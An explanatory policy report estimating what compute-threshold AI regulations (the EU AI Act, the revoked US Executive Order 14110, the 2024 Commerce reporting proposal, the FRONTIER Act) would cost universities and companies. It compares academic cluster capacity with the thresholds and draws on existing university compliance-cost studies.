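# What compute monitoring would cost universities and companies

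## What compute monitoring requires and where its costs arise

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Compute monitoring means tracking who uses very large amounts of it to build AI, and attaching legal duties to that use. It became government policy in October 2023, when President Biden, in Executive Order 14110, directed the US Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the largest models. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. By then the European Union had included a similar compute-based trigger for legal duties in its AI Act of 2024. EU enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). California and New York also have compute-based laws,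 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, uses the same measure.

The work needed to comply with a compute monitoring rule varies greatly. A rule may require an email every three months or a government's permission before training starts. The work may fall to the company that trains the model, the owner of the machines, or a supplier that then raises prices for everyone else, including universities.

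### Why regulators watch chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Chips are much easier to govern because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes this advantage to four properties.

Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips, often tens of thousands, wired together in a data centre. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a chip made by Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are also countable, each has a rated speed, and whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. Very few companies supply them. In early 2024 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC,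 made most of the advanced chips and depended on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its chips are calculating, and most data centres mix AI with other work. To find out, an authority needs the owner or the user to track the computing and report it, and much of the cost of compute monitoring comes from this tracking and reporting.

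### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second, as the distance a car has driven differs from how fast it goes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations, the highest threshold in the laws and bills discussed here, would take about 530,000 of these chips a week.

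Developers of language models usually estimate the total from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12).

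The other common method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Cloud companies already hold most of these figures because they bill customers by the chip-hour. With either method, the calculation costs very little. Researchers disagree about how well compute tracks danger, and so about what a threshold is good for, but this hardly affects the cost of the calculation.

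A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The main laws and proposals set it between 10^22 and 10^26 operations. The lowest figure comes from a consultation draft. *EU Commission*, by the law firm Orrick (2025), compares that draft with the final EU guidelines. The legal database Counsel Stack includes the California definition.

| Training compute (operations) | Regime | What it covers |
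| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | Draft EU guidelines, 2025 | General-purpose AI models |
| 10^23 | Final EU guidelines, July 2025 | General-purpose AI models |
| 10^23 | US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 10^26 | US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Any AI training run of this size |
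| 10^26 | California and New York laws | Frontier models and their developers |
| 10^26 | FRONTIER Act (US bill, 2026) | Frontier models and their developers |

### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

Record-keeping is the least demanding part of compute monitoring for a developer. A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must write and keep up to date technical documents covering the model's design, its training data, and the computing resources and energy it used. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request, so it can keep them in-house until then.

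A reporting duty requires someone to inform an authority, but not to get its permission. Developers in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations. The Commerce Department's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly notices of training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the following six months. The department would then have sent developers questions to answer within 30 days.

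A cluster's owner would have to register it whatever it runs, even if it never trains a large model. The proposal set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order behind it called for reporting each cluster's location and total computing power. A separate bill in the U.S. Congress uses the 10^20 figure to define a "covered data center". Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

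Customer checks, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC) rules, put the work on suppliers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of anyone using compute above a set amount, watch for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile supplied by the government. A chip seller can have the same kind of duty toward its buyers, but it has less control after the sale than a cloud company, which can cut a customer off at any moment, because it cannot take back a chip it has exported.

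The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the biggest developers would also have to retain a government-licensed verification organisation, which could access unredacted records at any time. Each higher tier of developers in the bill would also have to meet all the requirements of the tiers below.

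A licence is the heaviest duty because work cannot start until the authority has responded. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one such American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Developers of models with less compute would register in advance and run benchmark tests, while those with more would submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release. The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get permission before starting, though the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

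### What the duties cost

Staff time is the most visible cost. Staff have to find out whether a rule applies, collect the figures, file them and answer questions. US agencies express this time in burden hours, and the Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. This figure is a forecast, since nobody had yet filed under the rule.

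Legal costs arise early, because even an organisation far below a threshold may want to confirm that the rule does not apply to it. The Commerce proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres, though only those with a training run or computing cluster of the stated size would have had anything to report. Auditors charge fees and also take up the time of the engineers who must explain the model to them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that audits and in-depth testing are expensive and slow enough to constrain small organisations and academics, but it gives no figures for either.

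Security upgrades can cost far more than reporting. The Commerce proposal asked developers to describe their existing physical and digital protections. The EU requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to have adequate protections for the model and for the buildings and machines that hold it. Writing a description takes hours, but new protections may require equipment and permanent staff.

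Waiting for approval costs money even if the authority eventually grants it. If a developer has reserved 1,000 H100 chips at $1.80 an hour each, a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, every 30 days of waiting costs it about $1.3 million. An academic group may lose a doctoral student's last funded year. A reporting requirement alone need not cause these losses, because the developer can file its report and continue training.

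Hours, fees, equipment and idle chips leave records, so they can be measured once a rule is in force. The exposure of confidential plans is harder to price. A notice of what a company will train over the next six months would interest its competitors and foreign intelligence services, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a regulator's store of such information could become a prime target for espionage. The Commerce Department called the information extremely sensitive and promised to treat it as confidential. Companies would face a risk of loss that depends mostly on how well the agency guards its files.

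Fear of liability can also keep researchers from attempting some projects. The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for breaching an emergency order. A cautious laboratory might drop a project rather than risk a mistake. Such decisions don't appear in financial records, so claims about them rest on argument or, at best, on asking researchers what they would otherwise have done. The fear is also more plausible for projects just below a threshold than for those at a thousandth of it.

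### Fixed and variable costs

A fixed compliance cost is about the same however large the project is. The costs of reading the law, writing a security policy and appointing someone to deal with the regulator are all nearly fixed. Variable costs grow with the activity. A cloud company has more checks to run as it gains customers, a developer has more tests to run as it builds more models, and delay costs more when more chips sit idle. Definitions can turn a one-off cost into a recurring one. Heim and Koessler advise against counting fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, partly because developers might have to repeat their measurements and reports for every adapted version.

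Fixed compliance costs are proportionally larger for small projects. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $200,000 in staff time and legal advice whatever the size of the training run. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million, and for 10^25 operations $7 million. The $200,000 adds about 0.3% to the larger bill and 3% to the smaller. If computing costs fall in proportion to operations, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, and compliance costs nearly three times as much. These estimates cover only the final training run and exclude salaries, so the real ratios would be lower, but they would still rise as projects shrink.

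The economic case for a high threshold is that an organisation able to pay for 10^26 operations can probably also pay for a compliance officer. A high threshold protects small organisations only while they stay below it, and falling chip prices bring more of them up to it.

### Who files and who pays

The organisation that files a report may not end up bearing its cost. Cost pass-through is the share of a supplier's compliance cost that its customers end up paying. If checking its customers costs a cloud company $1 million a year and it recovers $600,000 through higher prices, the pass-through is 60%, and the other $400,000 comes out of its profits.

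The share of monitoring costs that suppliers pass on to customers depends on the market. When every supplier faces the same duty, all of them can raise prices without losing customers to one another. A supplier whose rivals abroad have no such duty will find this harder, and may move some of its data centres instead. Customers who cannot easily switch or buy less will pay more of the cost. Similarly, a developer that pays an auditor can try to recover the fee from the businesses that use its models.

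A university can bear these costs as a cloud customer or as a cluster owner. If it rents chips from a cloud company, a customer-check rule requires it only to prove its identity, but the company may pass on the cost of the scheme in its hourly price. If the university owns a cluster large enough to require registration, it does the filing itself and usually has few paying customers to share the expense. It then pays from its overhead budget or, where the funder allows, from a research grant that would otherwise have bought computing time.

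## Universities: what their clusters can train and what compliance already costs them

Harvard's Kempner Institute runs a cluster of 1,144 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. In October 2026 Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on new GPUs, enough for a second cluster of roughly the same size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, estimated that this would about double the university's AI computing capacity, but said the $25 million figure was not final.

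In an announcement from Harvard's Kempner Institute, its executive director says that very few academic institutions offer this much compute to a research community of its size. If the Kempner cluster cannot reach a threshold in a practical time, almost no university can therefore reach it.

### From a cluster to a threshold

The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is

t = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the threshold in operations, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's rated speed and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. With 1,100 chips, 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the Kempner cluster performs 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. It reaches 10^23 operations in about 227,000 seconds, or 2.6 days. Reaching 10^24 takes 26 days, 10^25 about nine months and 10^26 a little over seven years.

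The assumed speed is slightly high. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 144 A100s and 192 RTX PRO 6000s, all made by Nvidia. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the H100 and H200 are both rated at half that speed, just under 10^15. The A100 is rated at about 3.1 × 10^14.

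The institute advertises a peak of 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second for the whole cluster, which its chips could reach only with sparsity switched on. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, or 9 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^23 operations would take 3.2 days, one of 10^25 between ten and eleven months, and one of 10^26 nearly nine years.

Utilisation could also be below 40%. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed the training of several published models on one to eight GPUs of kinds academics own. With default settings, the Pythia language models took about six times as long as the chips' rated speeds implied, a utilisation of about 17%. Careful tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average. At 17% utilisation, an untuned run on the Kempner cluster would need a little over six days to reach 10^23 operations.

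Sharing the cluster affects training times more than these corrections do. Kempner's standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several users can share, to 96. An account using 96 GPUs would need 30 days to reach 10^23 and ten months to reach 10^24. A user with 16 GPUs would need six months to reach 10^23. Sabatini expects the new cluster to let researchers use many more GPUs in projects lasting months, but the university would run it separately from Kempner's. The times would halve only if a training run spanned both clusters.

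The Kempner cluster is also far below the Commerce Department's proposed cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Even its advertised peak is less than 2% of that.

### A national machine and a single laboratory

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public computing facility. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each of which joins an H100 to a conventional processor (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). The hardware and its building cost more than £200 million, and running the service for five or six years brings the total above £300 million.

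At the low end, a well-equipped laboratory might own a few dozen GPUs. The table's row for such a laboratory uses 32 chips as fast as an H100, and every row uses the same chip speed and utilisation.

| Who is training | GPUs | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 32 | 90 days | 2.5 years | 25 years | 248 years |
| Kempner account at its limit | 96 | 30 days | 10 months | 8 years | 83 years |
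| Whole Kempner cluster | 1,100 | 2.6 days | 26 days | 9 months | 7 years |
| Whole of Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 13 hours | 5 days | 53 days | 17 months |

With A100s instead, the laboratory would need nearly ten months to reach 10^23.

Isambard-AI could in principle train a model with 10^26 FLOP within its working life, but the run would occupy every chip for about a quarter of that time. That share of the machine's total cost is roughly £80 million of public money. The managers of a national facility are very unlikely to approve spending this on one model, because the facility exists to serve many users. One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a larger resource of 10,000 H100s planned for all Swiss universities. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in about nine and a half months.

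Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a UK programme that provides computing time to universities, public researchers and small companies. The government guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* also lists Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Cambridge has since added a system called Zenith, according to the university's *Dawn* page.

AIRR allocates time in GPU hours. On the assumptions above, a training run of 10^23 operations takes about 69,000 GPU hours. The largest awards came through the *AI open access call*, a 2026 competition for scientific projects.

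| AIRR route | GPU hours per project | Operations if spent on one training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | Up to 10,000 | Up to 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | Up to 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 7 × 10^22 to 2.2 × 10^23 |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 7 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 |

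These are upper limits, because most projects divide their hours among many small experiments, failed runs and the use of finished models, none of which add to the training compute of a single model. If one project received all 8 million GPU hours in the open access call, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

Shared machines could make reporting cheaper for the universities that use them. The operator must already record each project's GPU hours to enforce usage limits. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation that counted 414 AIRR projects at 43 universities. If a rule made the operator responsible for reporting, rather than each university, one office could draw up the figures for all 43, which might save each of them from having to work out whether it was covered.

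The British government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. A single linked machine with all of that capacity would have roughly 109,000 chips of the present kind. It would reach 10^26 operations in under a month and pass the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A single machine of that size is unlikely because AIRR already spans two cities, but the calculation suggests how quickly public computing could approach limits that now look remote.

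### What ordinary researchers can use

Most academics have far fewer resources than Kempner. For three weeks in April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues circulated a survey through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth. Fifty AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries responded, and about 60% of them were doctoral students. The questions covered what one person or project could use, not what a department owned.

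The typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days, and better-resourced respondents could use them for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. For 41%, the university cluster could not spread one job across several machines, which rules out large training runs however many GPUs the institution owns. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for GPUs to become free. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower.

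Their work was correspondingly small. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for fine-tuning, running finished models or training small ones. Only 17% trained models from scratch the way companies do, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

The sample is small and self-selected, and it predates purchases such as Kempner's 2026 expansion, which more than doubled that cluster. Its figures could be off by a fair margin without affecting the comparison, because they are so far from the thresholds. Four A100s running for a week at 40% utilisation perform about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a three-hundredth of 10^23.

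The timing experiments in the same study lead to a similar conclusion. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, took 18 days to train on four A100s. At full rated speed, those chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10^21 operations in that time. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, took 32 days on eight H100s, or at most 2.2 × 10^22 operations.

About 85% of the respondents had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines their institutions owned. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this to price: a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. Customer checks at cloud companies would therefore affect few of these researchers directly. Duties on hardware owners would matter more to them, because their universities own the machines.

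### Which academic users each threshold could catch

No academic user comes close to the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws, the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce proposal. New York's law also exempts universities, though they hardly need the exemption at this level. They could still reach the threshold if several institutions combined their time on a national machine for more than a year, or if public machines grew much faster than the threshold.

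The EU's presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP could apply to a national project that used all of Isambard-AI for nearly two months, or all of the Kempner cluster for about nine months. Such a project would need the backing of a government or a university president and would cost millions of dollars. Its organisers would know well in advance that they were approaching the threshold.

University projects can reach 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that the EU's final guidelines set for general-purpose models. A laboratory with 32 H100s could pass it in three months, a Kempner account in one month, and an AIRR project by using half of a large Innovator award on one model. Passing the threshold does not by itself create duties, because the EU rules also depend on what the model can do and whether someone has placed it on the market. However, academic consortia do release general models, as Swiss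 institutions did with Apertus.

The revoked US executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The AI open access call prioritises engineering biology and medical research, and it could give a single project up to twenty times that amount of compute. A threshold at this level would have applied to ordinary, publicly funded science as soon as the machines were available.

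The European Commission's draft threshold of 10^22 operations would have covered individual research groups, since eight H100s can perform that many in about five weeks. Raising the threshold to 10^23 excluded a group with that hardware, but not one with a share of a large university cluster. Limits on hardware can cover even more groups. For example, one proposal for an international agreement sets its threshold at 16 advanced chips, which would cover the 32-GPU laboratory before it trained anything.

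### What universities already spend on compliance

The closest evidence on what new reports would cost universities is what they already spend to comply with existing rules. Universities that take US federal money must account for grants, protect human subjects and laboratory animals, control exports of sensitive technology and disclose conflicts of interest. Several studies have estimated the cost of this work.

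In 1997, Stanford estimated that complying with regulations cost it about $20 million a year. The university considered this figure low because it left out the hours that staff and faculty spent on compliance meetings and paperwork. The estimate covers every rule the university followed at the time, so it is little help in predicting the cost of one new requirement.

*The Cost of Federal Regulatory Compliance in Higher Education* (2015), a much larger study led by Vanderbilt University, covered 13 institutions, from Berkeley to a community college, in the 2014 financial year. The researchers held about 600 interviews, mostly with central offices, and surveyed 3,500 people. They converted reported hours into money using salaries and benefits, then added outside fees, software and a share of overheads. The institutions spent 3% to 11% of their operating budgets, excluding hospitals, on federal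 compliance, with a median of 6.4%.

Complying with research rules alone cost institutions 11% to 25% of their research spending. The percentage tended to be higher for smaller research programmes, while institutions with large research budgets spent 11% to 17%. It also depended on the mix of subjects, because compliance cost more in biomedical research than in engineering or physics.

The study measured the combined cost of all federal research rules, so these percentages can't be used to estimate the cost of monitoring a computing cluster such as Harvard's proposed $25 million purchase. Managing grants and contracts was by far the largest item, at a median of 8.3% of research spending, while laboratory safety rules cost 1.6% and human-subjects rules 1.5%. The total is also inflated by work that a university would have done without any regulation. But it excludes construction and other capital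 spending, and therefore omits potentially one of the largest costs of compute rules, securing the building and the machines.

The relation between size and cost carries over more easily, because compute reporting has fixed compliance costs too.

### The closest comparison: disclosing foreign ties

Research security rules offer a more specific comparison. Since 2018 US agencies have tightened their requirements for researchers to disclose every job, affiliation and source of support, mainly to detect improper foreign influence. Like compute reporting, these rules require information to be given to the government but don't require a licence. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, surveyed its members about the cost of complying for *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022).

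Twenty-six institutions volunteered answers. The 22 with at least $100 million a year in federal research spending expected an average first-year cost of $444,008. This included about $140,000 for new staff, $91,000 for reassigned staff, $147,000 for information technology, and $66,000 for preparation and training. The median was about $269,000, so a few expensive cases raised the average. The four smaller institutions' estimates ranged from $60,000 to $150,000 and averaged $100,202.

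The smaller institutions paid $2.78 per $1,000 of federal research spending, almost three times the $0.98 that the larger ones paid. COGR acknowledges that four universities are too few to give a reliable ratio, but the Vanderbilt-led study also found that smaller institutions paid more relative to their research spending.

These figures are useful, but they are closer to estimates than to audited accounts, because they mix money already spent with forecasts for the rest of the year. COGR's members also had an interest in reporting high numbers, since they bear the cost and COGR campaigns for the government to pay more of it.

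Compute reporting should cost most universities less than disclosure rules do, because far fewer people would have to take part. Disclosure rules apply to every lead researcher who seeks federal money, and much of the expense comes from reaching, training and checking all of them. A compute report would cover one cluster or a handful of large training runs, so a university might need only a research engineer to collect the figures and an administrator to file them.

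COGR elsewhere uses $100,000 a year as a round figure for one junior member of staff, including benefits. As an illustration, if a compute report took between a tenth and a half of that person's time, it would cost $10,000 to $50,000 a year. Each year, that would be at most 0.2% of the purchase price of a $25 million cluster, but about 1% to 5% of the price of 32 H100s, which would cost about $960,000 at the price Khandelwal and colleagues give.

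A rule that counted all of an institution's compute together could create more work for decentralised universities, because someone would have to combine records from offices that have never shared them. At Harvard, for example, the medical school keeps its own cluster for sensitive medical data, Kempner has another, and the university is developing a central one. In COGR's survey, 22 of the 26 institutions had spent or expected to spend money on computer systems for the disclosure rules, and the costs they reported included coordinating separate systems that held disclosure information.

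A later COGR survey, *Data Management and Sharing (DMS) and the Cost of Compliance* (2023), put the annual cost of a National Institutes of Health rule at almost $1.4 million for a mid-size or large university. The rule requires funded researchers to plan how they will store and share data. The 34 institutions that responded gave no cost figures. They rated the burden on each office from 1 to 4, and COGR converted the average ratings into dollars, counting a 4 as $225,000, a 3 as $75,000, and anything up to 2.5 as nothing. Such estimates call for caution, because a different conversion would have produced a different total from the same answers.

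Respondents did, however, rate the expected burden as heaviest for faculty, ahead of libraries and computing departments. The EU's record-keeping duty resembles this rule in that developers must document their training data as well as their compute. If an academic group released a general-purpose model, documenting the data would probably take more of the researchers' own time than calculating the number of operations.

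### Faculty time

Faculty already report spending much of their research time on administrative requirements in repeated surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, which brings together federal agencies and research institutions. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports a share of about 42% in both 2006 and 2012, and COGR puts the 2018 result above 40%. At Virginia Commonwealth University, the figure for federally funded researchers was 44.6% (VCU, 2020).

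The Vanderbilt-led study found much lower shares, about 13% of working time for research faculty and 15% for research staff. Part of the gap arises because it measured compliance as a share of all working time, including teaching, and excluded writing grant proposals, while the Partnership's surveys measured administration as a share of research time alone. Both relied on people's own estimates of their hours, and researchers who resent paperwork may overestimate the time it takes.

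The surveys are useful evidence about the effect of adding to professors' existing load, but neither percentage predicts how much time a compute report would take. A professor whose group never trains a large model would spend none. Universities rarely reduce a professor's other duties when they add a form, so the time tends to come out of research and doesn't appear in any budget.

### Who pays inside a university

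US federal grants cover direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are for a particular project's researchers, materials and computing time. Indirect costs, also called facilities and administrative costs, are for things that many projects share, such as buildings, electricity and the compliance office. Each university negotiates its indirect cost rate with the government. At a rate of 53.3%, a grant with $1 million in eligible direct costs brings in another $533,000 for indirect costs.

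Federal rules limit the administrative part of this rate to 26% of eligible direct costs. Suppose a university has $100 million in eligible direct costs and spends $30 million on administration. It can recover only $26 million, so if a new reporting duty adds $50,000, the university pays all of it. COGR argues that, for this reason, the cap prevents any meaningful reimbursement of new compliance costs.

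The cap does not apply to facilities, so a university might recover some of the cost of physically securing a cluster through its negotiated rate, but none of the salary of the person who files the reports.

Smaller research institutions start from a worse position. The National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) reports COGR data, presented by one workshop speaker, on institutions with less than $50 million a year in federal grants. Their true indirect costs were 76% of direct costs. The cap lowered the rate they could recover to 61.5% on average, about 15 percentage points short of those costs, and the average negotiated rate was lower still, at 53.3%.

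In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health announced a policy that would have widened the gap by replacing negotiated indirect rates with a flat 15%. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the change that April. At 15%, the $1 million grant would have brought in $150,000 for indirect costs instead of $533,000, and a university would have had to cover the difference before paying for any new duty.

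A few institutions can fill the gap with private money. Harvard's Kempner Institute began with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, payable over 15 years. A Yale task force, citing a senior Harvard professor, put the share for computing at $150 million, which averages $10 million a year. Sabatini says that share includes engineers' salaries. The engineers who run the cluster already know how many GPUs each project uses, so a compute report would add little to their work.

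A small college has nobody in that position. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the institution had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. Even at 40% utilisation, that machine would need 28 years to perform 10^23 operations, so a training threshold at that level would not affect the college. The college would face costs if a rule applied to all owners of AI chips, or if the rule were so unclear that the college had to pay a lawyer to find out whether it applied.

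Where a duty does apply, the burden depends heavily on the size of the compliance office. A big university can give an extra report to an office that already handles dozens, but Northeastern University has only one and a half full-time posts for research security, according to the National Academies' workshop record. Hartwick College in New York State estimated in 2012 that compliance cost it about $300,000 a year, and perhaps as much as 7% of its non-pay budget if faculty time was included. A college of that size must hire someone, buy outside advice, or hand the work to a professor or the person who maintains its computers.

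Three of the four small institutions in COGR's survey had hired or planned to hire staff for the disclosure rules, but only one reported any spending on computer systems. COGR suggests that the others may have lacked the money for software and done more of the work by hand.

US research policy already uses a size limit to spare smaller universities some compliance costs. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains that universities must run a full research security programme, with cybersecurity, travel and training requirements, only if they receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. Disclosure requirements apply to institutions of every size. A funding limit exempts a small college however its researchers use their machines, while a compute threshold would exempt it only as long as its training runs stay small. A compute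 threshold would also exempt a large medical university that never trains a large model.

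## The 2024 US Commerce Department reporting rule and its estimate of 5,000 hours

The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal had no funding limit or academic exemption. Whether an organization had to report would have depended only on the size of its training run or cluster. The department also published an estimate of the working time involved, which can be used to work out what the rule would have cost.

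The proposal carried out section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden called for reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A separate Commerce proposal dealt with the foreign customers of cloud companies.

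The rule's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from businesses to find out whether American industry can support national defence. The department therefore justified the rule by its need to know how many companies were building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls, had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. BIS described that survey as a pilot in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

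### From the first notice to the last

The reporting duty would have applied to any AI training run of more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and to acquiring or developing a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Measured without sparsity, as the rule specified, that cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s, which would cost around $3 billion at the price Khandelwal and colleagues give.

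The notice in the Federal Register sets out the steps and deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Email BIS about current activities and plans for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days, repeated until complete |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
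| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

A developer's first email notifying BIS would have been easy to write. Most of the work would have been in answering the questions BIS sent afterwards, so the hours depended heavily on what it asked. The questions would have covered training plans, the physical and digital security of the training process, who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS could also have asked about anything else relevant to safety or national security.

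Some supporters wanted the questionnaire to be long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed asking for an inventory of each cluster's chips, its power use, and details of customers who bought significant amounts of compute, even below the threshold. It also suggested asking developers about employees who had recently left, and requiring any developer that unexpectedly decided on a reportable run to tell BIS promptly, for example within a week. Each addition would have made the department's 5,000-hour estimate less realistic.

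The last step was the longest, because a developer that gave its final notice of a training run in October would have owed BIS an email every quarter until July, 21 months later. Each email would take minutes, but someone would have to remember to send it. Owners of existing clusters had a bigger problem, because the proposal didn't make clear what they had to do after their first report. In its explanation, the department said companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but the text of the regulation provided only for confirming that there were no reportable activities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked BIS to clarify this.

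### Universities had only the threshold to protect them

The duty applied to every "covered U.S. person", a term that included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law. According to *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Winston & Strawn, academic institutions and research centres were among these organisations. A university that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have had the same deadlines and questions as the largest technology company, but no university was close to training one that large.

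The Mondaq version of the law firm's article gives the maximum penalty for wilfully failing to answer as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a large developer, but the possibility of prison would give a university's lawyers good reason to check whether the rule applied.

Universities had the least protection in biology, because they can reach the executive order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. The department left these models to a separate survey and did not estimate how many organisations would have to answer it or how long that would take.

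The general threshold could also have changed, because the order directed the department to update it. MIRI argued that it might need to be lowered, since the compute required for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. A threshold that followed this trend exactly would fall from 10^26 to 10^23 in less than seven years. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, instead feared that an outdated threshold would cover developers well behind the frontier, and asked for a review at least every six months.

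### Why the department expected no effect on small organisations

US agencies must normally analyse how a new rule will affect small businesses, small non-profits and small local governments. They can skip this analysis by certifying that the rule will not have a significant effect on a substantial number of these organisations. The Commerce Department certified this for its reporting rule, so it produced no analysis.

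The department argued that very few organisations could reach the thresholds. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, all well-resourced technology companies, and noted that small organisations do not usually have access to so much computing power. The training threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use. The department expected more developers to reach it over the next few years, but thought that updating the thresholds might limit the increase.

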